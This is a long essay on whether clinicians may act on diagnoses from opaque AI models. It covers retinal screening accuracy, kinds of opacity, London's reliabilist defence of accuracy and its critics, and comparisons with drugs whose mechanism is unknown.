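# Black-box medicine: must clinicians understand an AI diagnosis to use it?

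## What a black-box diagnosis is and what understanding one could mean

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Some accurate diagnostic programs are black boxes, and doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a clinician may act on a result when nobody, including the program's makers, can trace how the program reached it.

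Diabetic retinopathy is a good example. In this disease, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, which can cause blindness if untreated. The signs are visible in photographs of the back of the eye, and in 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a model that detects the disease in these photographs. The review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that they trained it on more than 128,000 retinal images that ophthalmologists had graded. The model takes a photograph and produces a score for "referable" disease, meaning disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. A doctor can open the model's file, but none of the millions of numbers in it is a reason why a particular patient scored high.

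Such models have been in clinical use for some time. Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA) had screened more than 600,000 patients in India when Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. ARDA flagged 97.0% of patients with severe or worse diabetic retinopathy and cleared 96.4% of those without it.

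### Training and scoring

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The model, a neural network, multiplies these by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function and does the same again, layer after layer, until a single score between 0 and 1 is left. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Training improves them. The training program compares the score for a photograph with the graders' label, works out the error, and changes every weight a little in whichever direction would have made the error smaller:

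new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

The program then moves on to the next batch of photographs, and it usually runs through the whole collection many times. No one types in a rule about haemorrhages or the other lesions that ophthalmologists look for. The developers choose the architecture and the learning procedure, as the bioethicist Wadden (2021) points out in *What Kind of Artificial Intelligence Should We Want for Use in Healthcare*, but they do not choose the numerical values that determine each diagnosis.

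Researchers test the finished model on photographs that were not used in training, and check each diagnosis against a ground truth, which is an independent finding for that photograph. They measure sensitivity, the share of sick people the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The model only gives a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The review *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* reports that Gulshan's model, with a strict threshold, reached 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity on one test set and 87.0% and 98.5% on another. The Croatian review gives more than 96% sensitivity and more than 93% specificity for the same model with the same weights, because its figures are for a looser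 threshold.

The AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gulshan's model had an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99, according to *Artificial intelligence promotes the diagnosis and screening of diabetic retinopathy*.

All these figures depend on how accurate the ground truth is. It can come from a biopsy or from what later happened to the patient. For Gulshan's model it was the majority vote of at least seven ophthalmologists, so a perfect score would have meant perfect agreement with that vote, and specialists don't always agree. In an Indian study of images from handheld cameras, *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, human graders reached about 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and the model reached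 94% and 96%.

A doctor also can't tell from any of these numbers how likely it is that a flagged patient is ill, because that depends on how common the disease is. The study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* ran an algorithm named DAIRET on 1,051 adults with diabetes in 2025. The algorithm flagged 271 of them, including all 25 whose disease warranted a referral. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, though on very few cases, and its specificity was 76%. The other 246 flagged patients had a milder form of the disease or none, so a flagged patient in that clinic had roughly a 9% chance of needing a referral for the disease.

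### Why nobody can read the weights

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) gives several reasons why an AI system may be opaque. A company may conceal how it works, the user may lack the technical training to understand it, or the model may be too large and complex for anyone to understand. Disclosure would solve the first problem and training would solve the second, but even if Google published every weight of the retinal model and every ophthalmologist learned linear algebra, nobody could understand the model from its weights.

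The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price was describing this last kind of opacity when he introduced the phrase "black-box medicine" to his field. *Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2015) defined it as "the use of opaque computational models to make decisions related to health care", and expressly excluded algorithms that their owners hide on purpose. Price was writing about personalised medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. One of his examples was a technique that tells two types of lung tumour apart by a pattern in the sequence data of 5,000 genes, which is too complex for anyone to put into a sentence. In practice, the kinds of opacity occur together. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) noted that patients, doctors and insurers who try to identify good algorithms lack both expertise and proprietary information.

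Hatherley and colleagues use Anders Søgaard's terms for two ways in which a model can be too complex for people to understand. Training opacity means that experts cannot explain how the training data produced the weights. Learning procedures are so sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples, that shuffling the 128,000 photographs and retraining would probably yield different weights. Inference opacity means that experts cannot explain why the finished model produces a particular output from a given input. They can inspect each step, which is simple arithmetic, but there are far too many steps to hold in short-term memory.

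A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. If a model had only two weights, anyone could follow how it produces an output, even if nobody could reconstruct how training had arrived at those weights. Inference opacity is the more pressing problem for a doctor seeing a patient, while training opacity matters more to someone who wants to know whether a flaw in the data has affected the weights.

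### Four things a clinician might understand

Wadden asks to whom a system should be transparent, and whether people want to know how it works or why it gives a particular answer. With a real patient, the "why" includes several questions. A clinician who complains that she does not understand the retinal model could mean that she does not know how it computes, which parts of this photograph drove the score, why those features go with disease in the body, or how reliable the model is for patients like this one. She can know any one of these without knowing the others.

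Suppose an ophthalmologist used to be a software engineer. She can sketch the network's layers and write out the rule that adjusts the weights. But this knowledge is the same for every photograph, so she can't use it to work out what raised the score of the one on her screen. It also doesn't cover physiology or error rates.

Her colleague has never written code, but he has a heat map, which is a post hoc explanation, one that a separate method adds after the black box has produced its result. Suppose the map correctly shows that the high score came from a patch that looks to him like ordinary retina. He now knows which input mattered, but not whether the patch holds an early sign of disease that nobody has described or a faint mark that one clinic's camera leaves on its pictures. If it is a camera mark, the model is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training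 data without being a sign of the disease.

Ophthalmologists know more about the body than about AI models. Long before anyone trained a network on photographs of the retina, they could explain how diabetes makes its vessels leak. But a doctor who knows this may still be unable to say whether the model responded to the leak, let alone how often the model is wrong.

A family doctor may know only a diagnostic AI's error rates. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician reviews the image at the point of care. In its trial of 900 participants at ten primary-care sites, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild disease. A doctor who knows only those two figures about the device can still have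 a fair idea of when to refer a patient.

How fair that is depends on the words "patients like this one", because a model's average accuracy may not hold for a particular kind of patient. DAIRET's specificity, for example, was lower in people under 65 and in those with type 1 diabetes. *From validation to public health impact* reports that Joseph and colleagues pooled 34 studies of retinal AI in real-world use and found 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity on images good enough to grade. Results varied between studies, and income level and camera type accounted for part of the variation. A young woman with type 1 diabetes, photographed with a handheld camera in a village, may differ greatly from the patients on whom those pooled figures are based. Such a difference between the patients or equipment a model was built on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and it can't be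 detected from the score itself.

Computer scientists have worked mostly on the first two gaps. Guidotti and colleagues, whose terms Hatherley and colleagues adopt, say users face a "model explanation" problem when they cannot understand the logic of the whole model, and an "outcome explanation" problem when they cannot understand the reasons for a single output. An interpretable model, built so that a person can read how each input contributes to the output, would do much to solve both problems. But it would not explain the underlying physiology, and researchers would still have to test it on patients.

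### Explaining a result and justifying it

An explanation is an account of how a result arose, whereas a justification is a reason to believe it. "The score is high because of the dark spot at the lower left" is an explanation, but it gives no reason to believe the score until somebody establishes that the spot is a haemorrhage. "This model catches 97 out of 100 severe cases in patients like yours" is some reason to take a flag seriously, but it doesn't explain why the model raised the flag. Hatherley and colleagues report that critics of post hoc explanations emphasize this distinction, arguing that even a perfect account of how a model reached its output would not show that the doctor ought to accept it.

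A reason can also justify a decision without helping anyone predict later ones. The preprint of the same article, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), describes a manager who turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, when his real worry is his own position. Lack of money is a good justification, but it is no guide to what he will do next, since he would still refuse if the money turned up. Similarly, a plausible medical rationale that had no part in producing a score may be sound medicine, but it will not help a doctor foresee when the score will change.

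The demand that medical programs supply both dates from the era of expert systems, programs that ran on knowledge people had written into them by hand. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a 1981 paper by the computer scientist Swartout, describes work with one that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could translate its own code into English, stating for example that a blood calcium level above 10 set a reduction factor to 0.75. It could not give the medical reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis itself, makes parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to take over setting its pace. The programmers knew this but did not need to put it in the code, just as one can follow a cake recipe, Swartout wrote, without knowing what the baking powder is for.

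In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had found that users wanted the missing part. One of them asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He reasoned that physicians question human consultants and will want to question a program too, especially because rules of thumb fail in unusual cases. He concluded that a program that gives medical advice "must be able to explain what it's doing and justify why it's doing it." His remedy, described more fully in *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), was to have a second program write the advice program from a store of medical facts and record which facts lay behind each step.

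Anyone could read the digitalis adviser's rules, but the program could not justify them, so being able to read a system's workings does not guarantee a justification for them. The adviser also performed well before it could give reasons. The editors who later reprinted Swartout's paper as a book chapter wrote that the program had reached "an excellent level of performance". Swartout could add the missing justifications because the people who wrote the program knew the reasons for its rules. A trained network such as the retinal model may have no such reasons to recover, because nobody wrote its weights.

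What a doctor needs to understand may also depend on what she has to do. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, list three difficulties that are supposed to arise when clinicians cannot understand a system's reasoning: they are not justified in accepting its output, cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and cannot rationally settle a disagreement with it. Suppose the retinal model flags an eye that looks healthy to the ophthalmologist. She could use the patch that drove the score to decide where to look again, and the model's error rate for such patients, alongside her own, to decide how far to trust her own reading of the eye over the model's. She may not need both, and neither may be enough for a patient who asks what is wrong with him. Is proven reliability for patients like this one enough for a clinician to act on a diagnosis, or must she also know what drove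 the result and why that would be a sign of disease?

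## The argument that proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on proven accuracy alone. In 2019 he argued that doctors may act on a diagnosis nobody can explain, provided researchers have shown that the model is accurate at that specific task. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and identified London and Luciano Floridi as the debate's two figureheads. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which are autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Opinion in the 34 publications was divided and did not shift in either direction over the six years they covered.

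London's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors often do not know how a disease arises or why a treatment works.
2. What trials have established is often firmer than the theory that is supposed to explain it.
3. Much clinical judgment is itself opaque to colleagues, and sometimes to the doctor who exercises it.
4. Preferring a less accurate model to a more accurate one costs some patients their health or their lives.
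5. Therefore a general demand that medical AI be explainable is unfounded.

### Where theory has misled doctors

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain beam, because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate how the bridge will behave under load. Doctors seldom have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London cites Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

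Some medical theories have harmed patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes of the armpit. They believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. Later, oncologists gave women with advanced breast cancer chemotherapy in doses high enough to destroy the bone marrow, then returned marrow they had collected from them beforehand. The theory was that a higher dose would kill more of the tumour, but it too failed in trials, after many women had been through the treatment.

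London adds that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval, although each had some rationale. In one trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to prevent the disease. They stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer, and more were dying, than in the comparison group.

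These cases are good evidence that a plausible theory cannot replace a trial, but weaker evidence that an explanation is worthless once the trial is done. They also concern a different kind of explanation. The surgeons had a theory about how cancer spreads, whereas a doctor who asks why the retinal model flagged an eye wants to know what the model responded to in the photograph. London limits his conclusion to fields where doctors know little about causes, which is not obviously true of diabetic retinopathy.

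He would answer that knowing the causes of a disease does not reveal what a model's associations mean. He mentions a system that predicted which patients would return to hospital and treated a negative cocaine test in a patient's record as a sign of higher risk. Anyone can read that association, but it does not show what the negative test indicates or what a doctor should do about it. A reader who mistakes such an association for a cause may act on it and do harm.

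The claim that clinical judgment is opaque is based on ordinary practice. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than the people in trials, so a doctor adjusts from experience. She may be unable to say what she drew on, and an equally qualified colleague may decide differently on the same facts. Blackman and Veerapen add that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of past cases and count its errors.

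London wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the model on data from varied settings to find where its accuracy drops. Before clinicians use it, a prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. After that, hospitals should keep auditing it as their patients and methods change.

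### "Lethal prejudice" in numbers

London wrote that without concrete assurance that something makes up for the lost accuracy, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." How large that compensating benefit would have to be depends on the numbers, and the ones below are hypothetical.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 600 have cancer. It can use a black box with 87% sensitivity or an interpretable model with 80%. Both have the same specificity, so they raise the same number of false alarms. The black box finds 522 of the cancers and misses 78. The interpretable model finds 480 and misses 120, 42 more than the black box misses.

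The interpretable model can still draw level if clinicians, because they can read its reasoning, notice where it has gone wrong and recover some of those 120 misses. Assume for now that they recover none of the black box's misses. Then the share they need is

(0.87 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.35

or 42 of the 120. If clinicians would also catch some of the black box's misses, for example because a patient has symptoms, the bar goes up. Recovering 10% of the black box's misses raises the required share to 41.5%, and recovering 20% raises it to 48%.

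Finding 35% of the missed cancers would be difficult because they are spread among all the people the model cleared. With a specificity of 95%, the interpretable model would clear about 94,550 people, and only one in roughly 790 of them would have cancer. Radiologists might find 42 of those cancers with the model's help if they look at every image anyway, but they will find none if nobody looks at the images the model clears.

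The size of the gap in sensitivity matters as much as the recovery rate. If the black box were only one percentage point more sensitive, clinicians would need to recover only 6 of the 120. The 42 missed cancers would not all be fatal, since doctors would find some later but still in time, and some would never have harmed the patient. The calculation also leaves out any false alarms that a readable model might help doctors dismiss.

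Blackman and Veerapen argue that the best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all possible models. That is true, but the two could be equally accurate, and developers do not have the best possible model of either kind. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

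### Justified belief without an explanation

London's position fits a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer can explain that process. People who see rain through a window are justified in believing that it is raining, even if they do not know how eyes work.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) is the main statement of this view in medicine. Durán and Jongsma call the view computational reliabilism. They argue that evidence of an algorithm's reliability justifies a doctor's belief in its result, without her having to see how the algorithm works. This evidence, which they call "reliability indicators", includes validation, robustness tests, the algorithm's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. ARDA's results in India would count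 as one such indicator.

Reliabilists face what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that the reliability of a process depends on how one describes it. "ARDA reading photographs of Indian patients" may be very reliable, while "ARDA reading handheld photographs of young women with type 1 diabetes" may be less so, and a single diagnosis can fit both descriptions. London's rule that doctors should use a model only for validated tasks is a practical answer, but somebody still has to decide how narrowly to define the task.

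A justified belief that a patient is ill does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma accept this and say that doctors must still deliberate about which action is acceptable and desirable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but stress the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. The two are also hard to separate, because deciding how many cancers a "reliable" model may miss is itself a value judgment.

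Maya Krishnan reaches a similar position on the three problems that opacity is supposed to cause for clinicians. She calls them justification, discrimination and reconciliation (when the system and a human expert disagree). She argues that interpretability is only one possible way to solve them, so people should look for whatever works best.

A tested record of accuracy could justify relying on an AI's diagnosis. Auditors can check for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing error rates between groups. They may have to do this even when people can understand how the model works, because a factor that looks harmless, such as a postcode, can stand in for ethnicity.

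Disagreements between a model and a doctor are harder to resolve. Suppose the retinal model and the ophthalmologist are each right about 90% of the time, and they disagree about one eye. She can't tell from their records which of them is right about that eye. She can examine it again or take a second kind of image, and that may settle the question without an explanation of the model's reasoning. But if a model predicts a stroke within five years and the doctor doubts it, she may have no further test to order.

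### From an accurate model to a healthier patient

The most direct attack on London's fourth premise comes from Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. They grant that medicine's existing black boxes are a powerful argument against banning opaque AI altogether. But they deny that a more accurate model necessarily makes patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its output and may not. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people to whom the algorithm seems opaque.

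In the screening example, a slight aversion to the black box would cancel its advantage. If doctors acted on all 480 correct flags from the interpretable model but dismissed 42 of the black box's 522, or 8%, both programmes would treat 480 people. Hatherley and colleagues therefore use London's phrase against him, saying that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

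They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious regions of an image. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist would look anyway. That is reasonable for false alarms, but less so for misses if a pathologist who has come to rely on the system looks less carefully at the rest of the image.

Doctors are reluctant to rely on diagnostic AI, but the reason is less clear. The review *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports that physicians remain wary of AI that reads images with little or no supervision. Two of the papers it covers suggest that physicians are wary because nobody can explain the AI's recommendations for individual patients. But another review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, reports that explanations can raise clinicians'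 trust in a system, lower it or leave it unchanged.

London has a good reply, because he already asks for prospective trials that measure patients' outcomes. If doctors in such a trial ignore the black box, the results will show that their patients do no better. So the objection is decisive against anyone who would adopt a model because of its score on stored images, but much weaker against London's full set of conditions. It does mean that the trial has to show that doctors using the model do better than doctors using the alternative. Doctors could do better with an interpretable model even if it has lower sensitivity. Grote takes roughly this view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it stops a model from working on new patients or stops clinicians and machines from deciding well together.

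### What a doctor owes a patient

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) objects even to reliable black boxes. He argues that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that doctors cannot provide it unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. A patient who gets bad news without an explanation may refuse to believe it and delay treatment. He also cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to follow their treatment.

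He allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box when the patient's outlook is so poor that there is little to lose. She may also use it as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion herself. The second exception would cover a good deal of diagnosis. For example, an ophthalmologist who overlooked a small haemorrhage in a photograph can see it once the AI flags it.

But the co-pilot rule excludes the cases in which a black box could help most, those where it detects something no doctor can confirm by looking. If the 42 extra cancers in the screening example were of that kind, doctors who followed Chan's rule would leave them untreated unless another test confirmed them, and patients would be seriously harmed for lack of an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen also point out that doctors already make diagnoses they cannot fully explain. They call a disease "idiopathic" when they do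 not know its cause, and they diagnose some conditions only by ruling out everything else.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, makes a narrower objection that is easier to defend. He accepts that validation may sometimes be enough for a doctor to defer to a black box, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he borrows, an AI system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. She will want to know why this is better than less drastic surgery, and hearing that the system is very accurate does not help her weigh the two. The right treatment depends partly on what she values, but whether she has cancer does not, so validation can justify more deference to an AI's diagnosis than to its ranking of treatments.

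### Fairness when there is not enough to go round

London judges models by patient outcomes. In *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues argue that when a resource is scarce, patients also have a claim to a fair procedure, and that this requires reasons people can inspect.

Their example is the allocation of livers for transplant. Most countries have ranked patients by a score calculated from three blood measurements, which predicts who will die soonest without a transplant. Britain uses a more complicated formula with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, but anyone can still work out how much each variable counts. Neural networks predict more accurately how long a particular liver will last in a particular patient, but they do not show how much each variable counts. Developers can leave out ethnicity and home address, but a combination of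 clinical variables may stand in for them. A patient who drops down the list, and may die as a result, cannot find out whether this was the reason.

Rueda and colleagues do not rule out black boxes even here. They think accuracy may come first when every patient will be treated, as with three livers and three compatible patients. When some patients will go without, they want hospitals to explain why they adopted the model and which ethical principles guide the allocation. They also report that the public tends to agree with London. In one study, people gave up interpretability for accuracy when the two conflicted in allocating scarce treatments. In another, most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, although they preferred explanations in criminal justice.

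Opponents in Blackman and Veerapen's review reply that fairness in health care requires good reasons for decisions and a chance to challenge them, but has never required people to understand how medical tools work. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that opening up the algorithm is not the best way to secure procedural fairness or the ability to contest a decision. An audit could show whether a liver model disadvantages an ethnic group overall, which would be grounds for changing the model, but not whether one patient lost her place because of that disadvantage. So the objection keeps some force where doctors ration treatment, but less in ordinary diagnosis, where finding one person's disease does not usually deprive another of treatment.

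### One standard for doctors and machines

London's point about opaque clinical judgment matters only if doctors and machines should meet the same standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that they should in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. They think we can fairly ask a machine only for the kind of reasons people give one another, in terms of beliefs and aims, since we don't ask doctors to explain their decisions in terms of neurons.

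Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations. One reason to agree is that a flawed model repeats its flaw in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. But a flaw repeated so exactly is easier to find and correct than the varied habits of a thousand doctors. Another reason is that a doctor can question a colleague, for example by asking whether she would say the same of a younger patient. If a model works from a patient's records, though, the doctor can change the age and run it again, and the answer may be more dependable than the colleague's. This is harder to do when the model works from a photograph.

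The magazine The Psychologist covered a study whose researchers warned against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to stricter standards than the less accurate people they would replace. The magazine commented that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier and needs clear evidence.

### Evidence that would settle the premises

All four of London's premises are at least partly empirical. Few people deny that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. Researchers could test whether trial results are more reliable than theories by listing treatments that had a well-supported mechanism before their trials and counting how many failed. The failure rate of new drugs gives a rough estimate, but it includes drugs based on weak theories as well as strong ones.

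Researchers can also measure how opaque doctors are. They could give several doctors the same cases and see how often their diagnoses agree. They could then ask each doctor for her reasons, change the factor she named, and see whether her diagnosis changes. If it usually does, her reasons explain her diagnosis better than Zerilli and colleagues suppose, and a doctor is less of a black box than London claims.

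Measuring what patients lose when doctors prefer a less accurate model would take two kinds of study. The first would test the best interpretable model and the best black box on the same patients, from hospitals that had no part in building either, to see whether their accuracy differs at all. The second would randomly assign clinics to one model or the other and count the cancers that doctors found, the false alarms they acted on and, eventually, the deaths. If doctors found as many cancers with the interpretable model as with the black box, London would have no reason to object to their choosing it. If they found 42 fewer, anyone who still preferred the interpretable model would have to say what those 42 patients gained in return. A trial can't decide whether having an explanation is worth missing 42 cancers.

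## Drugs used before anyone knew how they worked

London defends relying on proven accuracy partly by comparing AI diagnoses with drugs. Doctors could prescribe aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, so London argues that they may also act on a diagnosis from a well-tested black box. The strength of the comparison depends on what doctors knew about those drugs at the time and on how much a diagnosis resembles a drug.

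### Four drugs

On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a man while a surgeon operated on a tumour in his neck. The patient lay still, and within months surgeons in Europe were using ether too. Nobody knew how it made people unconscious, but doctors still learned to give it more safely. In 1847 the London physician John Snow worked out how temperature changes the amount of ether vapour in the air, and he built an inhaler to control that amount. Around 1900 two researchers independently noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are stronger, and for much of the following century most scientists believed that the drugs disturbed the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most now think that anaesthetics act on proteins in those membranes, but they still disagree about which proteins matter for the inhaled gases.

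Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. The gap was 72 years, a little shorter than the "nearly a century" London gives.

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade came to lithium through a mistaken theory. He suspected that something in the urine of manic patients was poisoning them, and he used a lithium salt in his experiments on guinea pigs because it dissolved easily. The animals became lethargic, and in 1949 he reported that lithium had greatly improved ten patients with mania. Lithium is poisonous in excess, and one of the ten died of it the next year. Doctors now adjust the dose by measuring lithium in the blood, although how the drug steadies mood is still uncertain.

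A more recent case is dronedarone, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2009 for certain irregular heart rhythms. Its label gives the mechanism as "unknown". *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) compares how four reference sources list the drug's targets, the molecules it binds to in order to work. One source listed a single potassium channel, and another listed a different potassium channel and two adrenergic receptors. A third listed 18 proteins and marked each one's role as unknown, and the fourth gave no primary target. None of them included the channel that probably explains how dronedarone slows the heart, although researchers had published that finding several years earlier.

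### How many drugs have no known mechanism

Lewis's *Mystery Mechanisms* quotes the pharmaceutical chemist Peter Imming as saying that if doctors threw out every drug whose molecular mechanism is unknown, "we wouldn't be left with a lot". Published counts of such drugs vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

By earlier estimates, 7% of approved drugs have no known target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) took 1,382 approved drugs from a public database and set aside those that a protein target could not be expected to explain, such as diagnostic agents. Of the rest, 78 had no target on record. The researchers used software to compare the chemical structures of these drugs with molecules known to bind to each of more than 2,500 targets, then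 searched the literature for confirmation. Most of the 78 already had a plausible target in the published literature, and only 13, about 1% of the original 1,382, still had none.

A doctor can know what a drug binds to without knowing why that helps. In *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013) read the labels of 902 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012. The labels gave a known mechanism for 67.6% of the drugs and 85.2% of the biological products, such as antibodies. For drugs that act on the nervous system the figure was 19.8%, and for anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic drugs it was zero.

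The zero partly reflects cautious wording. That class includes relatives of aspirin such as ibuprofen, which pharmacologists have known since the 1970s to block prostaglandins. So Imming exaggerates if he means that the drugs' targets are unknown, but he is close to the truth about psychiatric drugs if he means that no one can fully explain how they help. *Not every drug has its target* (2022) points out that some drugs may work without binding to any particular molecule.

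### What the law requires of a drug

American law does not require anyone to know how a drug works before it is approved. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug is effective.

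According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, a company asks the FDA for permission to test a drug on people after laboratory and animal work. It runs trials in three phases with increasing numbers of participants, then submits the results. The FDA continues to monitor the drug's safety and effectiveness while it is on the market.

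Manufacturers must describe a drug's mechanism on its label or state that it is unknown. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a study of why the FDA turned down or delayed new drugs between 2000 and 2012, sorted the deficiencies into effectiveness, safety, manufacturing and labelling, with no category for a missing mechanism. Still, companies that understand a drug's mechanism well may be able to shorten or skip the second phase of trials, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*.

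### A good theory that killed patients

Unlike lithium, encainide and flecainide had a rationale that made medical sense. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping and kills within minutes. People with many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and both drugs suppressed extra beats. Cardiologists therefore expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely, although, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that they reduced sudden deaths.

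*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), enrolling people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first tried the drugs on each patient and kept for the main comparison only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, as the theory required. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or to a placebo.

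The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for about every 21 people treated (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

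Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, describes two philosophers' competing views of what went wrong. Jeremy Howick argues that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when the body is complicated and poorly understood, and that randomised trials are often a better guide. Bennett Holman replies that cardiologists had never agreed on what this mechanism implied. Bernard Lown, who championed the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress these beats.

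Holman blames the drug companies' influence. The FDA and the companies organised a conference on what evidence the drugs needed for approval. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support and, in Holman's account, prevented critical discussion. The FDA then accepted the suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence, although some of its staff doubted that it was.

If Holman is right, CAST is a poor example of what careful reasoning about mechanisms can do. But even an honest panel could not have known whether suppressing the extra beats would save lives, because nobody had tested that. The trial supports London on this point, and it also shows why he wants models tested on patients' outcomes. Suppressing extra beats and scoring well on stored photographs are both surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about.

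### What doctors gain from knowing a mechanism

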